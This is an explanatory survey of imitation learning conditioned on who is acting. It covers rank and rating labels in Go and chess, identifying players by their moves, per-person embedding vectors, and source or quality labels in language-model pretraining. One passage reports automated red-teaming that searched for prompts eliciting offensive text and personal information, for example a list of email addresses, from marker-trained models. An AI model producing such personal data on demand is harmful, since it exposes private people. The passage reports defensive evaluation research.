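Someone on the forum asked whether the network could guess a player's rank. The developer hadn't tried, but suggested adding up the log probabilities the network gives the player's moves at each rank, then converting the totals into probabilities. This is the posterior formula with ranks in place of demonstrators and equal starting weights. The developer also suggested limiting the effect of very surprising moves, since the network may be unreliable on them. If the network gives a strange move a probability of 1% at one rank and 0.01% at another, that move alone changes the odds between those ranks by a factor of a hundred.

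### How much the moves reveal about rank

Chen, Shih and Wu (2025), in *Strength Estimation and Human-like Strength Adjustment in Games*, trained a network specifically to estimate rank. It gives each move a strength score β, and the score for a rank is the average over moves by players of that rank. At each training step, the network sees seven moves from each of eleven ranks and learns to put the averages in the right order. For each rank i in turn, training raises

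P(rank i beats all weaker ranks) = exp(βᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βⱼ)

where j runs over rank i and every weaker rank. To estimate the rank of new games, the method averages their scores and picks the rank whose average is closest.

The estimator was trained on 495,000 Go games from the server FoxWeiqi, with ranks from 3–5 kyu to 9 dan. It identified the exact rank more than 80% of the time from 15 games, and 97.5% of the time from 100. A network trained to classify single positions by rank reached 49% with 100 games. When predictions within one rank counted as correct, the estimator was almost 80% accurate from a single game. On Lichess chess games, divided into eight rating bands of 200 points each, it needed 26 games to reach 80%.

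The researchers drew the games at random from everyone with the same rank, so individual quirks averaged out. These figures may therefore not hold for 15 games by one person, whose rank could be harder to identify if their style is unusual.

The errors also reveal problems with the labels. Accuracy was lowest for 8 dan, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the wide range of strength at 9 dan, where professionals and Go programs also play. Weaker 9-dan players drop to 8 dan and make that rank harder to distinguish. New accounts can start no higher than 3 dan, so some 3-dan players are much stronger than their rank. A policy trained on games from the same server and conditioned on 3 dan would also imitate some of these newcomers.

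Chen and colleagues also used the scores to control a search, favoring moves whose scores were close to the target rank's. They had to train the estimator on random moves as an additional, weakest rank, because otherwise it misjudged moves that people rarely play, and the program was far too weak at every setting. With this training, the program's win rate against its own 5-dan setting fell from 73.6% at the 9-dan setting to 4.0% at the 3–5 kyu setting. It matched 51.3% of human moves, compared with 42.6% for an earlier way of adjusting strength.

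### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build bases and command armies in real time. Its matchmaking rating, or MMR, works much like Elo. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) first learned by imitating human games, and its network received each player's MMR as an input. The input had one level for each thousand points, with all players from 6000 upwards in the top level. Outside this imitation stage, the developers fixed the input at 6200.

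AlphaStar Unplugged (2023), a later DeepMind benchmark for learning from recorded games alone, also gives the network the player's MMR during training and sets it to the highest value when the agent plays. This resembles conditioning on a high return, but MMR describes the player instead of the result of one game.

AlphaStar's network also received a summary of the strategy in a human game, including the order in which the player made the first buildings and units. A rating doesn't contain this information, because one player rated 6200 may attack early while another with the same rating builds up an economy.

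### A typical player of that strength

Two chess players can reach the same rating in different ways. Suppose half of the 1500-rated players blunder on 2% of their moves in the middlegame and 18% in the endgame, and the other half do the reverse. A policy that sees only the board and the rating will blunder on 10% of moves in both phases. Its overall blunder rate is right, but no 1500-rated player in the data blunders equally often in both phases.

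A policy with full history can do better, because the earlier moves are evidence of which type of player it is imitating among those with the same rating. After 20 middle-game moves without a blunder, there is a 97% probability that the player is the type with the weak endgame, and the policy's blunder rate in the endgame rises to almost 18%.

Researchers disagree about how much the previous positions matter in chess. Tang and colleagues left them out of Maia-2, describing their effect as anecdotally small. Monroe and colleagues tested the effect with a 5-million-parameter Maia-3 network, whose accuracy was 54.0% with the current position alone and 55.4% with the previous seven as well. The gain was largest for weaker players.

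Accuracy was the same with 31 earlier positions as with seven. If the history helped by giving information about the player, as has been suggested, that information should keep accumulating and accuracy should improve with more positions. The recent moves may instead mostly reveal the current plan, or the part of the board the player has just been looking at.

### The ceiling on accuracy

No model can match every human move, because people with the same rating choose differently in the same position. If 40% of 1200-rated players choose one move and the rest split evenly between two others, a policy given only the position and the rating can match at most 40% of them.

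Monroe and colleagues think that accuracy in predicting the moves of weak and intermediate players has leveled off at about 50%. They argue that these players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, while strong players are more consistent but have reasons that are harder to learn. The paper's measurements fit this account. A larger network improved predictions of strong play several times more than predictions of weak play, and for very strong players Maia-3 beat earlier models without search by up to 5 points.

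This is indirect evidence for a ceiling on accuracy, since the models compared might share a weakness. The ceiling also depends on the information the model receives. Including earlier moves raised accuracy most for weak players, and identifying the individual player could raise it further.

### Ratings with little data

Few games come from players at the extremes. In 2020, about 5% of Lichess players were rated below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Maia-2 puts everyone rated 2000 or higher into one category, so it gives the same answer for 2050 and 2700, and it probably imitates mostly players near 2000. Its training data contain 4.7 million games for each pairing of equally rated players. They contain only about 230,000 games between players below 1100 and players at 2000 or above, even though the team deliberately favored such mismatches.

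For Maia-3, Monroe and colleagues aimed to draw equal numbers of games from 22 rating bands. This balancing gives players in sparsely populated bands more weight in the loss, but it can't add new examples of their play.

Gaps between well-covered ratings are easier to fill. When Chen and colleagues trained their Go estimator only on 9-dan and 3–5-kyu games, it still reached 80% accuracy across all eleven ranks, though it needed 38 games instead of 15. Adding 4-dan games to the training data reduced this to 21. The estimator also used 100 games from each rank, including those left out of training, to find that rank's average score.

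Requests beyond the range of the data are riskier. Maia-3's two codes stand for ratings of 0 and 5000, and the strongest people are rated around 3000, so the strong code never makes up much more than 60% of the input in training. A user can still request 4000, and the network will produce moves, but it has no human games at that level to learn from. The results can be hard to check even at ratings that people do reach. Allie's test set contains only 205 positions from players above 2850, too few to bring the margin of error below 7 percentage points, so Monroe and colleagues added newer games. Maia-3's accuracy dropped above 2600, and they leave open whether the best players are harder to predict or the model hasn't learned their play.

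## Conditioning on an individual demonstrator

A rating narrows the imitated crowd to players of similar strength, and a name narrows it to one person. If the policy knows that demonstrator i is playing, the posterior over demonstrators is certain from the first move, and the ideal imitator is

π*(a | h, i) = πᵢ(a | h)

Even when a policy is conditioned on one person, the history can still reveal that person's current plan or how well they are playing that day. But each person supplies only a small fraction of the data, so it matters how much players of equal strength differ and how many games it takes to learn the difference.

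### One network per person

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, fine-tuned a separate copy of the chess network Maia for each of 400 Lichess players, each with at least 20,000 games played. On average, the copies matched 4 to 5 percentage points more of their player's moves than the Maia network closest to that player's rating. Memorized openings can't fully explain the gain, because the comparison leaves out the first ten half-moves and the gain persisted late in the game, where almost no position had appeared in training.

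The size of the gain depended on how many games the person had played.

| Games by the player | Nearest Maia | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, fine-tuning made the predictions worse, probably because the network overfitted. Even with 40,000 games, a model of the typical player would also have predicted most of the moves that the personal model predicted.

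Even a 5-point gap in accuracy adds up over many moves. Suppose a player's own model matches 55% of their moves and another player's model matches 50%. Over 4,000 moves, or roughly 100 games, the first gets about 2,200 right and the second about 2,000, while chance shifts each total by only about 32. Running all 400 models on 100 games by one player and picking the model with the most correct predictions identified the right player 98.3% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 95% when the first ten half-moves of each game were excluded, and to 55% when the first thirty were excluded.

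The personal models also reproduced people's mistakes. From only the moves that cut a player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, the same method identified the player 98.9% of the time. This test seems to have included openings, so the method may have relied partly on mistakes that players repeat in their favorite openings.

### How recognizable a player is

Identifying people from their decisions is called behavioral stylometry. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a network solely for this task. The network turns each game into a list of 512 numbers, and training moves the lists for one person's games closer together and further from those for other people's games. To identify someone, the method averages the lists for 100 of their games and finds the candidate whose own average is closest.

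Given only the moves from move 15 onwards, the network picked the right player out of 2,844 candidates 86% of the time, and out of 41,184 candidates 54% of the time. It did well even among players rated near 1900, so it wasn't simply recognizing strength. On the 400 players from the fine-tuning study, it was right 95% of the time from move 15, compared with 55% for the personal models. The games evidently contain information about who is playing that a count of correctly predicted moves doesn't capture.

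Using complete games raised accuracy among the 2,844 players to 98%, but a crude method that compared only the first five moves reached 93%. Much of what makes a chess player recognizable is therefore a memorized repertoire of openings.

Strong players are harder to tell apart. The network, which had trained on amateurs, identified top-ranked players among 2,157 candidates only 31% of the time. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten copies of a chess network on one grandmaster each, which raised accuracy on that grandmaster's moves by an average of 2 points. Nine of the ten copies predicted their own grandmaster better than the other copies did on average, and the tenth did very slightly worse.

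A player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position, so accuracy, or how often a model's move matches the player's, may be the wrong measure. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) instead compares the distribution of a model's moves with that of the player's moves. For models of 16 world champions, adding search lowered accuracy but brought the distributions closer.

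### A vector for each person

Storing a whole network for every player is expensive, and it fails for people with few games. The alternative is one shared network f with parameters θ, which also receives a short list of numbers eᵢ, the vector for person i. Training adjusts θ and all the vectors together to minimize

− Σᵢ Σₜ log f(aₜ | sₜ, eᵢ)

where the inner sum runs over person i's recorded moves. When a newcomer u arrives, the researchers freeze θ and adjust only e_u on the newcomer's moves. There are so few numbers to fit that a handful of games can be enough. The cost is that e_u can express only differences that the network learned from other people.

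Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, used the vector to blend small add-on modules called adapters. A player's vector zᵢ sets the weights αₖ, and these change a layer of the frozen base network from W₀ to

W₀ + (Σₖ αₖAₖ)(Σₖ αₖBₖ)ᵀ, with α = softmax(zᵢ)

The matrices Aₖ and Bₖ make up the k-th adapter, which all players share. Softmax turns the numbers in zᵢ into positive weights that add up to 1. The chess version has 32 adapters and mixes them separately for eight slices of each layer, so a player's vector has 256 numbers. Training covered 47,864 players and took about 13 seconds of processor time per player, compared with 20 minutes to train a separate network for each. The chess version was within a percentage point of the separate networks in accuracy.

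The vectors raised average accuracy from 54.4% to 59.0%. Some of that gain probably comes from capturing each player's skill, since the base network learned from everyone and apparently received no ratings. The method also works in Rocket League, a car soccer video game with continuous movement. For 2,000 players, it raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 53.1% to 56.1%, and it identified players from 100 five-minute games 86.7% of the time.

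*Matilda*, the chess project that builds on Maia-3, starts from a model that already takes the player's rating into account. It represents each player with a vector of 32 numbers. *Matilda* reports that these vectors lowered the loss by only 0.4% for players rated 2500 and above. The gain grew as ratings fell, reaching 1.4% for players rated 1000 to 1250. These gains are much smaller than those from fine-tuning a whole network, though the measures differ and 32 numbers can't describe a person in much detail.

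### Maia4All

Fitting a vector for a new player on top of Maia-2, which takes a rating as input, hardly helps the model imitate that player. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) argue that Maia-2 was trained on only eleven vectors, one for each rating category, and so never learned to respond to finer differences. Their system, Maia4All, adds a preparatory stage.

The method begins with 100 players from each rating category who have many games. Each of these 1,100 "prototypes" gets its own vector, and the network continues training on their games. A second network learns to recognize which prototype played a set of moves. For a newcomer, this network finds the most similar prototypes, and the newcomer's vector starts as a weighted average of theirs. The system then adjusts that vector on the newcomer's own moves.

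| Method | 20 games | 500 games |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 with the player's rating | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Fitted vector, no prototype stage | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Prototype stage, vector starts from rating | 52.5% | 53.1% |
| Prototype stage, vector starts from similar players | 53.2% | 53.7% |

The 1.8-point gain from 20 games equals what fine-tuning Maia achieved with 5,000, so Tang and colleagues call their method 250 times more data-efficient. But the two studies used different players and base networks, and fine-tuning gained about 5 points with 40,000 games. Twenty games seem to be enough to learn roughly how a person plays. Adjusting the shared network as well as the vector lowered accuracy with 20 games and raised it slightly with 500.

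Given about 20 of a player's games, the recognition network also picked the correct player from 1,100 candidates 89% of the time. These candidates were apparently the prototypes it had been trained to recognize, so the test is easier than identifying a player it had not been trained on.

Tang and colleagues tried the same two stages on writing. They fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters on 100 authors with many books in Project Gutenberg, a library of free texts, and gave each author a vector. Then they fitted vectors for 30 authors with little text, using 1,000 to 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each. With 2,000 tokens, perplexity was 16.5 for the two-stage method and 16.8 for the base model with a directly fitted vector. The two-stage method had a lower loss for 22 of the 30 authors and a higher loss for the other eight. The improvement is small. The test also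 measured only how well the model predicted an author's text, not whether its own text would pass for that author's.

### Dropping, averaging and interpolating the vector

*Matilda* replaces the player's vector with a shared "generic" one 10% of the time during training, so that the policy has a vector to use when a user doesn't say whom to imitate. Because all players share the generic vector, the network's best prediction with it is the weighted average over players, as it would be without conditioning on the player.

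A network trained only on individual vectors may have no such fallback. Tang and colleagues gave the network from their prototype stage a newcomer's old rating vector without fitting it, and accuracy was 50.1%, below Maia-2's 51.5%. Training on individuals had changed how the network used its input, so the old vectors no longer suited it. A weighted average of similar prototypes' vectors, also without fitting, scored 51.7%.

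A network with both kinds of vector could also exaggerate a player's habits by applying classifier-free guidance to the difference between the two. Moves that the player chooses more often than most people do would become even more common.

Omi and colleagues merged two players' games and fitted one vector to the combined set. This vector was close to the average of the two players' own vectors. For 100 pairs of a weak and a strong player, they also moved in small steps from the weak player's vector to the strong player's, and had the intermediate player at each step play 1,000 games against the strong one. The win rate rose roughly linearly until the two were evenly matched.

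They describe the styles produced this way as human-like but never seen before. Their measurements don't establish whether an intermediate player resembles any real person. They measured strength and the average effect of a player's moves on features such as king safety, and a policy that alternated between the two players' habits would also score in the middle on both.

A policy with little memory, trained on two people's games under one label, mixes their choices position by position. An averaged vector close to the merged vector learned for that label would probably also cause some alternation between the two players. This is less of a problem in chess, because the pieces on the board show which player's plan is under way. Running a stylometry network on the intermediate player's games would help check for alternation, since it could show whether the games fall near one real player, between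 two, or far from everyone.

The resemblance can be loose. In the language-model test, the closest match for Ray Bradbury was a blend of 67% Emerson Hough, who wrote Westerns, and 33% August Strindberg, the Swedish playwright. Few readers would recognize Bradbury in this blend, but starting from it still improved predictions of his text.

Shifting a player's vector in a chosen direction can also change how the model plays. Omi and colleagues averaged the vectors of players who make unusually good use of a pair of bishops, subtracted the average over all players, and added the difference to 2,000 other players' vectors. Those players' models then used their bishops more, and their play changed modestly in other respects.

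Deliberately switching between the people a policy imitates can make it stronger. Frisoni and colleagues combined five of their grandmaster networks into one, with a small component that decides at each step how much to use each network. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, the combination scored 15 points more than the network they started from, while the best single grandmaster copy scored 11.5 more. It also beat combinations of networks trained on random shares of the same games. The combined network doesn't play like any one grandmaster, just as a greedy policy trained on many people doesn't match any one of them.

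### Recordings without names

All of these methods require labels showing which recordings belong to the same person. In web video, the channel name is only a rough guide to identity, and it also correlates with the logo, microphone and choice of games. Researchers have therefore looked for codes that separate styles of behavior without labels.

InfoGAIL, published by Li, Song and Ermon in 2017, extends adversarial imitation learning. The policy receives a random code c, and a second network Q tries to work out the code from what the policy does. Training rewards the policy for making this easy, by increasing

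E[log Q(c | s, a)] + H(c)

where H(c) is the entropy of the code. This quantity is a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the behavior, so each value of the code has to produce something recognizably different. In a driving simulator, the codes came to stand for passing another car on the left or right, and for taking a turn on the inside or outside of the road.

In *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (2019), Lynch, Khansari and colleagues recorded people operating a simulated robot with no assigned task. One network compressed each short stretch of play into a code, or latent plan, and the policy learned to reproduce the actions from the code, the current state and the state at the end of the stretch. The codes clustered by task, although no one had labeled the tasks.

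In both cases the codes captured people's actions rather than their identities. The objectives favor this. Suppose two drivers each pass on the left half the time and differ only in that one brakes first in 60% of passes and the other in 40%. A two-valued code for the side lowers the loss on that choice by 0.69 nats per pass, while a code for the driver lowers the loss on braking by only 0.02. Encoding the driver becomes the better choice only if the code must stay the same across all of a person's recordings, which requires knowing which recordings come from the same person.

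Chess shows how far a person's own choices can outweigh their identity. McIlroy-Young and colleagues split one player's games as White by whether the player opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. The averages of the two halves were as far apart, on average, as those of different players, even though the stylometry network had trained to put one person's games together and never saw the openings. A method without labels would probably treat these as two people. (When Omi and colleagues split players' games without regard to opening, each player's parts had similar vectors.)

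### Do latent actions carry identity?

Latent actions, the codes that stand in for unrecorded key presses, might contain information about the player as well as the action. No published experiment appears to have tried to identify players from latent actions inferred from gameplay video. The nearest evidence comes from *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision* (2026), in which a small classifier identified with 100% accuracy which of two robots had produced a latent action. But the robots had performed different tasks, so the classifier may have recognized the task rather than the robot.

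*Action Transfer Across Character Body Plans in Latent-Action World Models* (2026) also found that latent actions for animated characters leak information about the character's body, and that smaller codes leak less and transfer better to other bodies. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (2026) suggests that codes learned without motion labels may describe incidental features such as optical flow, the pattern of movement across the image. Adding motion labels removed the visible traces of the source robot.

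Other results suggest that the codes mostly describe movement. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) replaced the latent action in one video with one from another, which changed the motion and largely preserved the scene. *Motion-Focused Latent Action Enables Cross-Embodiment VLA Training from Human EgoVideos* (2026) found that human hands and robot arms doing the same thing received the same codes. Both results are illustrations from selected examples, and a code that transfers well can still contain faint traces of its source.

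In a video game, everyone controls much the same character, so differences between bodies matter less, but a player's habits could still show up in the codes. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) found that codes learned from natural video describe movement relative to the camera, and in a first-person game the player moves the camera with the mouse. One code would reveal very little about who turned the view, but thousands together could identify the player, as many chess moves together can. To test this, researchers would have to train a classifier to identify players from the codes for some of their videos and test it on their other videos, with logos and webcam images masked and every player doing the same task.

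## Quality and source labels in language-model pretraining

A language model learns from far more people than any game policy does, and its developers seldom know who wrote the text. But a web page's address can serve as a label, as a video's channel name can, and a program can add further labels by scoring the text. Researchers have tested such labels on up to 160 billion tokens. By comparison, VPT's 70,000 hours of video contain about five billion frames at twenty frames a second.

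### Codes for the source

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia, old books, news sites, Amazon reviews and 45 Reddit forums. Each training sequence began with a code for its source. They used the usual language-modeling loss, with the code as an extra input. Some texts also had finer labels, such as the star rating of a review or the full address of a news page.

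After training, the user chooses the code. When the prompt was "A knife", the model continued with a scream under the code for horror stories and with a four-star product review under the code for reviews. The code could also be a web address, even a made-up one. Keskar and colleagues wrote three in the style of CNN's website, each about a US president meeting a British prime minister. The model wrote about Bush and Blair when the address contained the year 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't measure how often the steering works.

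Keskar and colleagues also used the model to find the source most likely to contain a given text. This is the same calculation as the posterior over demonstrators, with sources in place of people. They gave every source the same starting weight, because the sources' true shares of the data favored the large ones too heavily. Small details of the text can change the result. The top source for "Global warming is a lie." was a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was a forum for simple explanations.

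### Good and bad sentences

A source label limits the model's imitation to people who write in one place, but they may write well or badly. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labeled text by quality instead. They wanted a model to avoid offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. For each goal, an automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text. The team put a "good" marker before those that passed a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model then trained on all the text by ordinary prediction, and at test time it was given the "good" marker first.

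This is return conditioning with a sentence's score as the outcome. So an ideal model given the "good" marker writes what people usually write, except for the sentences that fail the test.

The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens of text for each task. The generated text had an average offensiveness score of 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after pretraining with the markers, a thirteenfold drop.

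Korbak and colleagues compared the markers with a filter that discarded documents with a poor average score and repeated the rest until the model had seen the same number of tokens. Filtering performed well, and beat the markers at producing well-styled code. However, on personal information and code style, it moved the model's output furthest from that of a much larger model. The team used this distance, a forward KL divergence, as a rough measure of general ability. It penalizes a model for missing things that the larger model writes, as a filtered model is likely to do.

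The difference is smaller on other measures. The team fine-tuned the models from the offensive-language experiment on eight language-understanding tasks. They averaged 72.1 after standard pretraining, 71.4 with markers and 71.0 with filtering. Two methods that weighted sentences by their score did worse, at 58.2 and 66.0. On programming problems, only filtering matched standard pretraining, and only when the model had a hundred tries per problem.

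The markers also label single sentences, while the filter keeps or discards whole documents, so a rude sentence in a long, otherwise polite article probably survives the filter. Korbak and colleagues found that markers worked substantially better on sentences than on whole documents. Some of the markers' advantage may therefore come from labeling individual sentences rather than from keeping the bad text.

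### Labeling from the start or at the end

The usual way to improve a language model's behavior is to pretrain it on everything and correct it afterwards. Korbak and colleagues tested this by training three models with the same markers and the same total amount of text. The text had markers throughout training for the first model, only in the last half for the second, and only in the last tenth for the third. Their scores on personal information were 0.0013, 0.0018 and 0.0023 respectively, where lower is better. The gap on offensive language was also clear.

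The third model was at a disadvantage that had little to do with what it had learned earlier. Adding two new markers to the trained model's vocabulary made it worse for the first 100 million tokens, almost a third of its training with markers. Korbak and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning, the more common method of correction, because their attempts at it weren't competitive. The experiment is good evidence for labeling early rather than late, but weak evidence that labeling beats the best methods of later correction.

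They then searched for prompts that would make the models produce undesirable text. Another language model wrote new prompts over ten rounds, using the most successful earlier ones as examples. On offensive language and personal information, the average score of the model with markers stayed up to ten times better than the standard model's, but it worsened with every round without leveling off.

For offensive language, the worst single prompt gave an average score of 0.96 on the standard model and 0.16 on the model with markers. By this measure, the model with markers did worse on personal information. Its worst prompt, a list of five similar email addresses, led it to produce one piece of personal information for every 17 characters it wrote. The standard model's worst prompt produced one for every 28.

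The position of the marker may explain this. It came before the prompt, and the model received no new marker before its reply. In training, the "good" marker never came before a sentence in which the scorer had found personal information, so there were no examples of "good" followed by a list of email addresses. The data therefore doesn't determine what the network does next, as with a requested return that no player achieved.

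A model trained with markers also learns to produce the bad text, and a user who can supply the "bad" marker can ask for it, whereas filtering gives users no such marker.

### Junk data and source tokens

Labels can also change how quickly a network learns. To measure how many facts a network could store, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated short biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer, and counted how much of this information a trained network could reproduce.

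In one experiment, an eighth of the training text consisted of useful biographies, and the network saw each useful fact 100 times. The other seven-eighths described people from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared once or never. The network couldn't learn these people, but including them cut its capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 compared with training on the useful biographies alone. The reduction was a factor of 3 when each useful fact appeared 300 times, and 1.3 when it appeared 1,000 times. Capacity didn't fall when the other seven-eighths repeated the same thousand people.

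Unlabeled poor data would not harm an ideal imitator, because a useful biography begins with a name that determines the rest, whatever other biographies the data contains. The damage therefore comes entirely from limited training. Such data can affect a real network even in situations where only good demonstrators are present.

Allen-Zhu and Li then put one special token in front of every useful biography. The loss of capacity shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and with 300 repetitions it disappeared. The token had no built-in meaning, but the network learned during training that the text after it was worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting the website's name in front of every Wikipedia paragraph.

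The result also supports filtering. A network trained without any junk, as a perfect filter would allow, stored twice as much after 100 repetitions as the network trained with the special token, and it needed an eighth of the training. Keeping poor data with a label makes sense only if the data teaches something useful. Offensive forum posts still teach grammar, and a clumsy player still shows how to open an inventory, but a list of random facts about strangers teaches nothing useful.

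### Adding an address and then removing it

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested real web addresses at a larger scale in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Their method, MeCo, puts the website's domain name before each document for the first 90% of training. The loss covers only the document, so the model isn't trained to predict the domain names. The last 10% of training omits the names so that the model learns to work without them.

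The models in the main experiment had 1.6 billion parameters and were trained on text from DCLM, a collection of web pages already filtered for quality. The table gives the average score on ten question-answering and reasoning tests, with no address in the prompt.

| Training | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| Standard, on text that a classifier selected | 160 billion | 56.0 |
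| Standard | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| Address on all documents | 160 billion | 50.3 |
| Address on a random 90% of documents | 160 billion | 56.4 |
| Address for the first 90% of training (MeCo) | 160 billion | 56.7 |

MeCo matched a model trained on 240 billion tokens while using 33% less data. This saving corresponds to a gain of one point, because scores rise so slowly at this stage of training that 80 billion extra tokens add only that much. The gain was also uneven, with a rise of 5.2 points on one test and falls of about one point on three others. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, but MeCo also beat standard training at three other model sizes and on two other text collections, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

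The model didn't get better at predicting text in general. Its perplexity on held-out documents without addresses was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for standard training. This agrees with the theory, since seeing labels in training can't improve on the best possible prediction for text without labels.

The last stage matters because a model that has always received an address does badly without one, as the fourth row of the table shows. Maia4All's network had a similar problem when it received a rating code it had not trained on. Mixing labeled and unlabeled documents throughout training, as *Matilda* does with its generic player vector, recovered most of the lost performance. Removing the labels at the end worked slightly better.

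Users can still put an address in the prompt after the final stage of training. On a test of common-sense questions, with no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Invented addresses suited to each test raised the ten-test average slightly, from 56.7 to 57.2. Starting with Wikipedia's address made the generated text less toxic, though the reduction was smaller for the standard model.

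### Labels without meaning

Gao and colleagues' most useful result for other kinds of data came from replacing every address with a random string shared by all documents from the same site. The average score was 56.7, the same as with real addresses, so the labels only had to show which documents belonged together.

The grouping had to be fairly fine to give the full benefit. Labels with only the ending of the address, such as "org", scored 56.2. Labeling only the most common sites also gave less than the full benefit, even when those sites supplied 65% of the text. Short topic descriptions written by another language model did about as well as addresses, but generating them took as much computing time as the pretraining.

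Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The network may learn which groups are worth attending to, as in the junk-data experiment, or the labels may help it organize what it learns without any judgment of quality. They don't have evidence to decide between them. The random strings are compatible with both, because a network can learn from the documents that a particular string goes with useful text.

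### The cost of labels when the prompt is short

A model that receives a source label has less need to infer the source from the text. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this weakness with artificial languages. Each sentence came from one of 32 grammars, determined by five choices, each between two sets of rules. In training, half of the sentences began with a label that gave the first one, three or five of these choices, and the other half began with blanks instead.

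The researchers then removed the labels and tried to read the grammar from the network's internal activations. With only five tokens of text, they did no better than chance if the network had trained with three or five choices in the label, and clearly better if it had trained without labels. By 50 or 100 tokens, the difference had mostly disappeared.

They also gave each network the beginning of a sentence and checked whether it finished the sentence grammatically. The columns show the length of the beginning.

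| Choices in the label | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

When the beginnings were long, labels with one or three choices helped by a few points, and labels with all five choices made little difference. When the beginnings were only five tokens long, detailed labels made results much worse.

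Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern with the same weighted sum that describes the ideal imitator, with labels in place of demonstrators. The network has to infer the label from the text so far and predict the continuation under each label. Labeled sentences train only the prediction, because the label is already in the input, so the network learns to infer labels only from the unlabeled half of the data. The extra training in prediction helps when the prompt is long and the label is easy to infer. When the prompt is short, the network infers the label poorly, which makes everything it generates afterward worse.

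In the Minecraft example, suppose a policy learns with the labels "builder" and "miner" and then plays without them. If it hasn't learned to infer the label at all, it keeps the starting weights of 75% and 25% throughout the game. The chance of a step towards the trees stays at 70%, so the policy takes ten such steps in a row in about 3% of games, compared with 26% for the ideal imitator. The policy has full memory but switches between demonstrators at every step, because it never learned to use its memory to infer the label.

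That is an extreme case, and the collapse in the table may be partly due to the test. On unlabeled text, all the networks had the same average loss, which Higuchi and colleagues attribute to the two effects canceling out. But the loss was also the same, to within 0.0005, at the fifth and tenth tokens, where the weakness should show. The test's sentence beginnings came from a grammar that pooled all the rules, so they could combine rules that never appeared together in a training sentence. A network that relies on clean labels might handle such mixtures especially badly.

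MeCo's final stage should reduce the problem because it makes the network infer the source again, and the grammar study didn't include such a stage. But Gao and colleagues mostly tested their models with five worked examples in the prompt, a setting where the grammar study also found labels helpful, so their results provide little evidence about short prompts.

### From text to behavior priors

The robot and Atari experiments with outcome labels show that keeping poor data, labeling it and asking for good output works for actions as well as text. The text experiments add three practical details. A label should cover a short stretch of play rather than a whole video, because the same player can be careful in one minute and careless in the next. Labels should be present from the start of pretraining. A final training stage without labels lets the policy run when no label is given.

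The result with random strings may be the most valuable, since web video has few quality labels but nearly always has a channel name. Researchers could give the policy an arbitrary code for each channel without knowing anything about the player's skill. If gameplay resembles text, this could speed up learning even where the code never identifies a good player. However, a video dataset may contain only hundreds of channels, as NitroGen's does, and each may cover only one or two games, so the code could end up indicating the game.

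A code such as a channel number wouldn't give users the control they have with text. Someone can invent a web address for a language model because the words in it mean something, but an invented channel number means nothing to a policy. Game policies that take only images also can't receive written requests. VPT's caption experiment added a text input, but it steered the policy only weakly.

Quality labels are harder to obtain for gameplay than for text. The classifier that scored offensive language was trained on nearly two million comments labeled by people, and it could score a sentence without context. A single key press cannot be judged good or bad until its consequences appear, and judging those requires knowing the player's aim.

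Labeling only some of the data might be enough. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with only a fraction of its pretraining text labeled. For video, that suggests labeling recordings where the outcome is visible, such as ranked matches that display the result, and leaving the rest unlabeled.

Playing without a label is hardest at the start of a game. A language model's prompt usually reveals something about the expected author, but a game policy in a new world has no history. If labels do weaken inference from short contexts, the policy would perform worst in the opening seconds, when its first actions decide whether it becomes a builder or a miner. A user can avoid this by supplying the label at the start of every game, provided that the label describes what the user wants.
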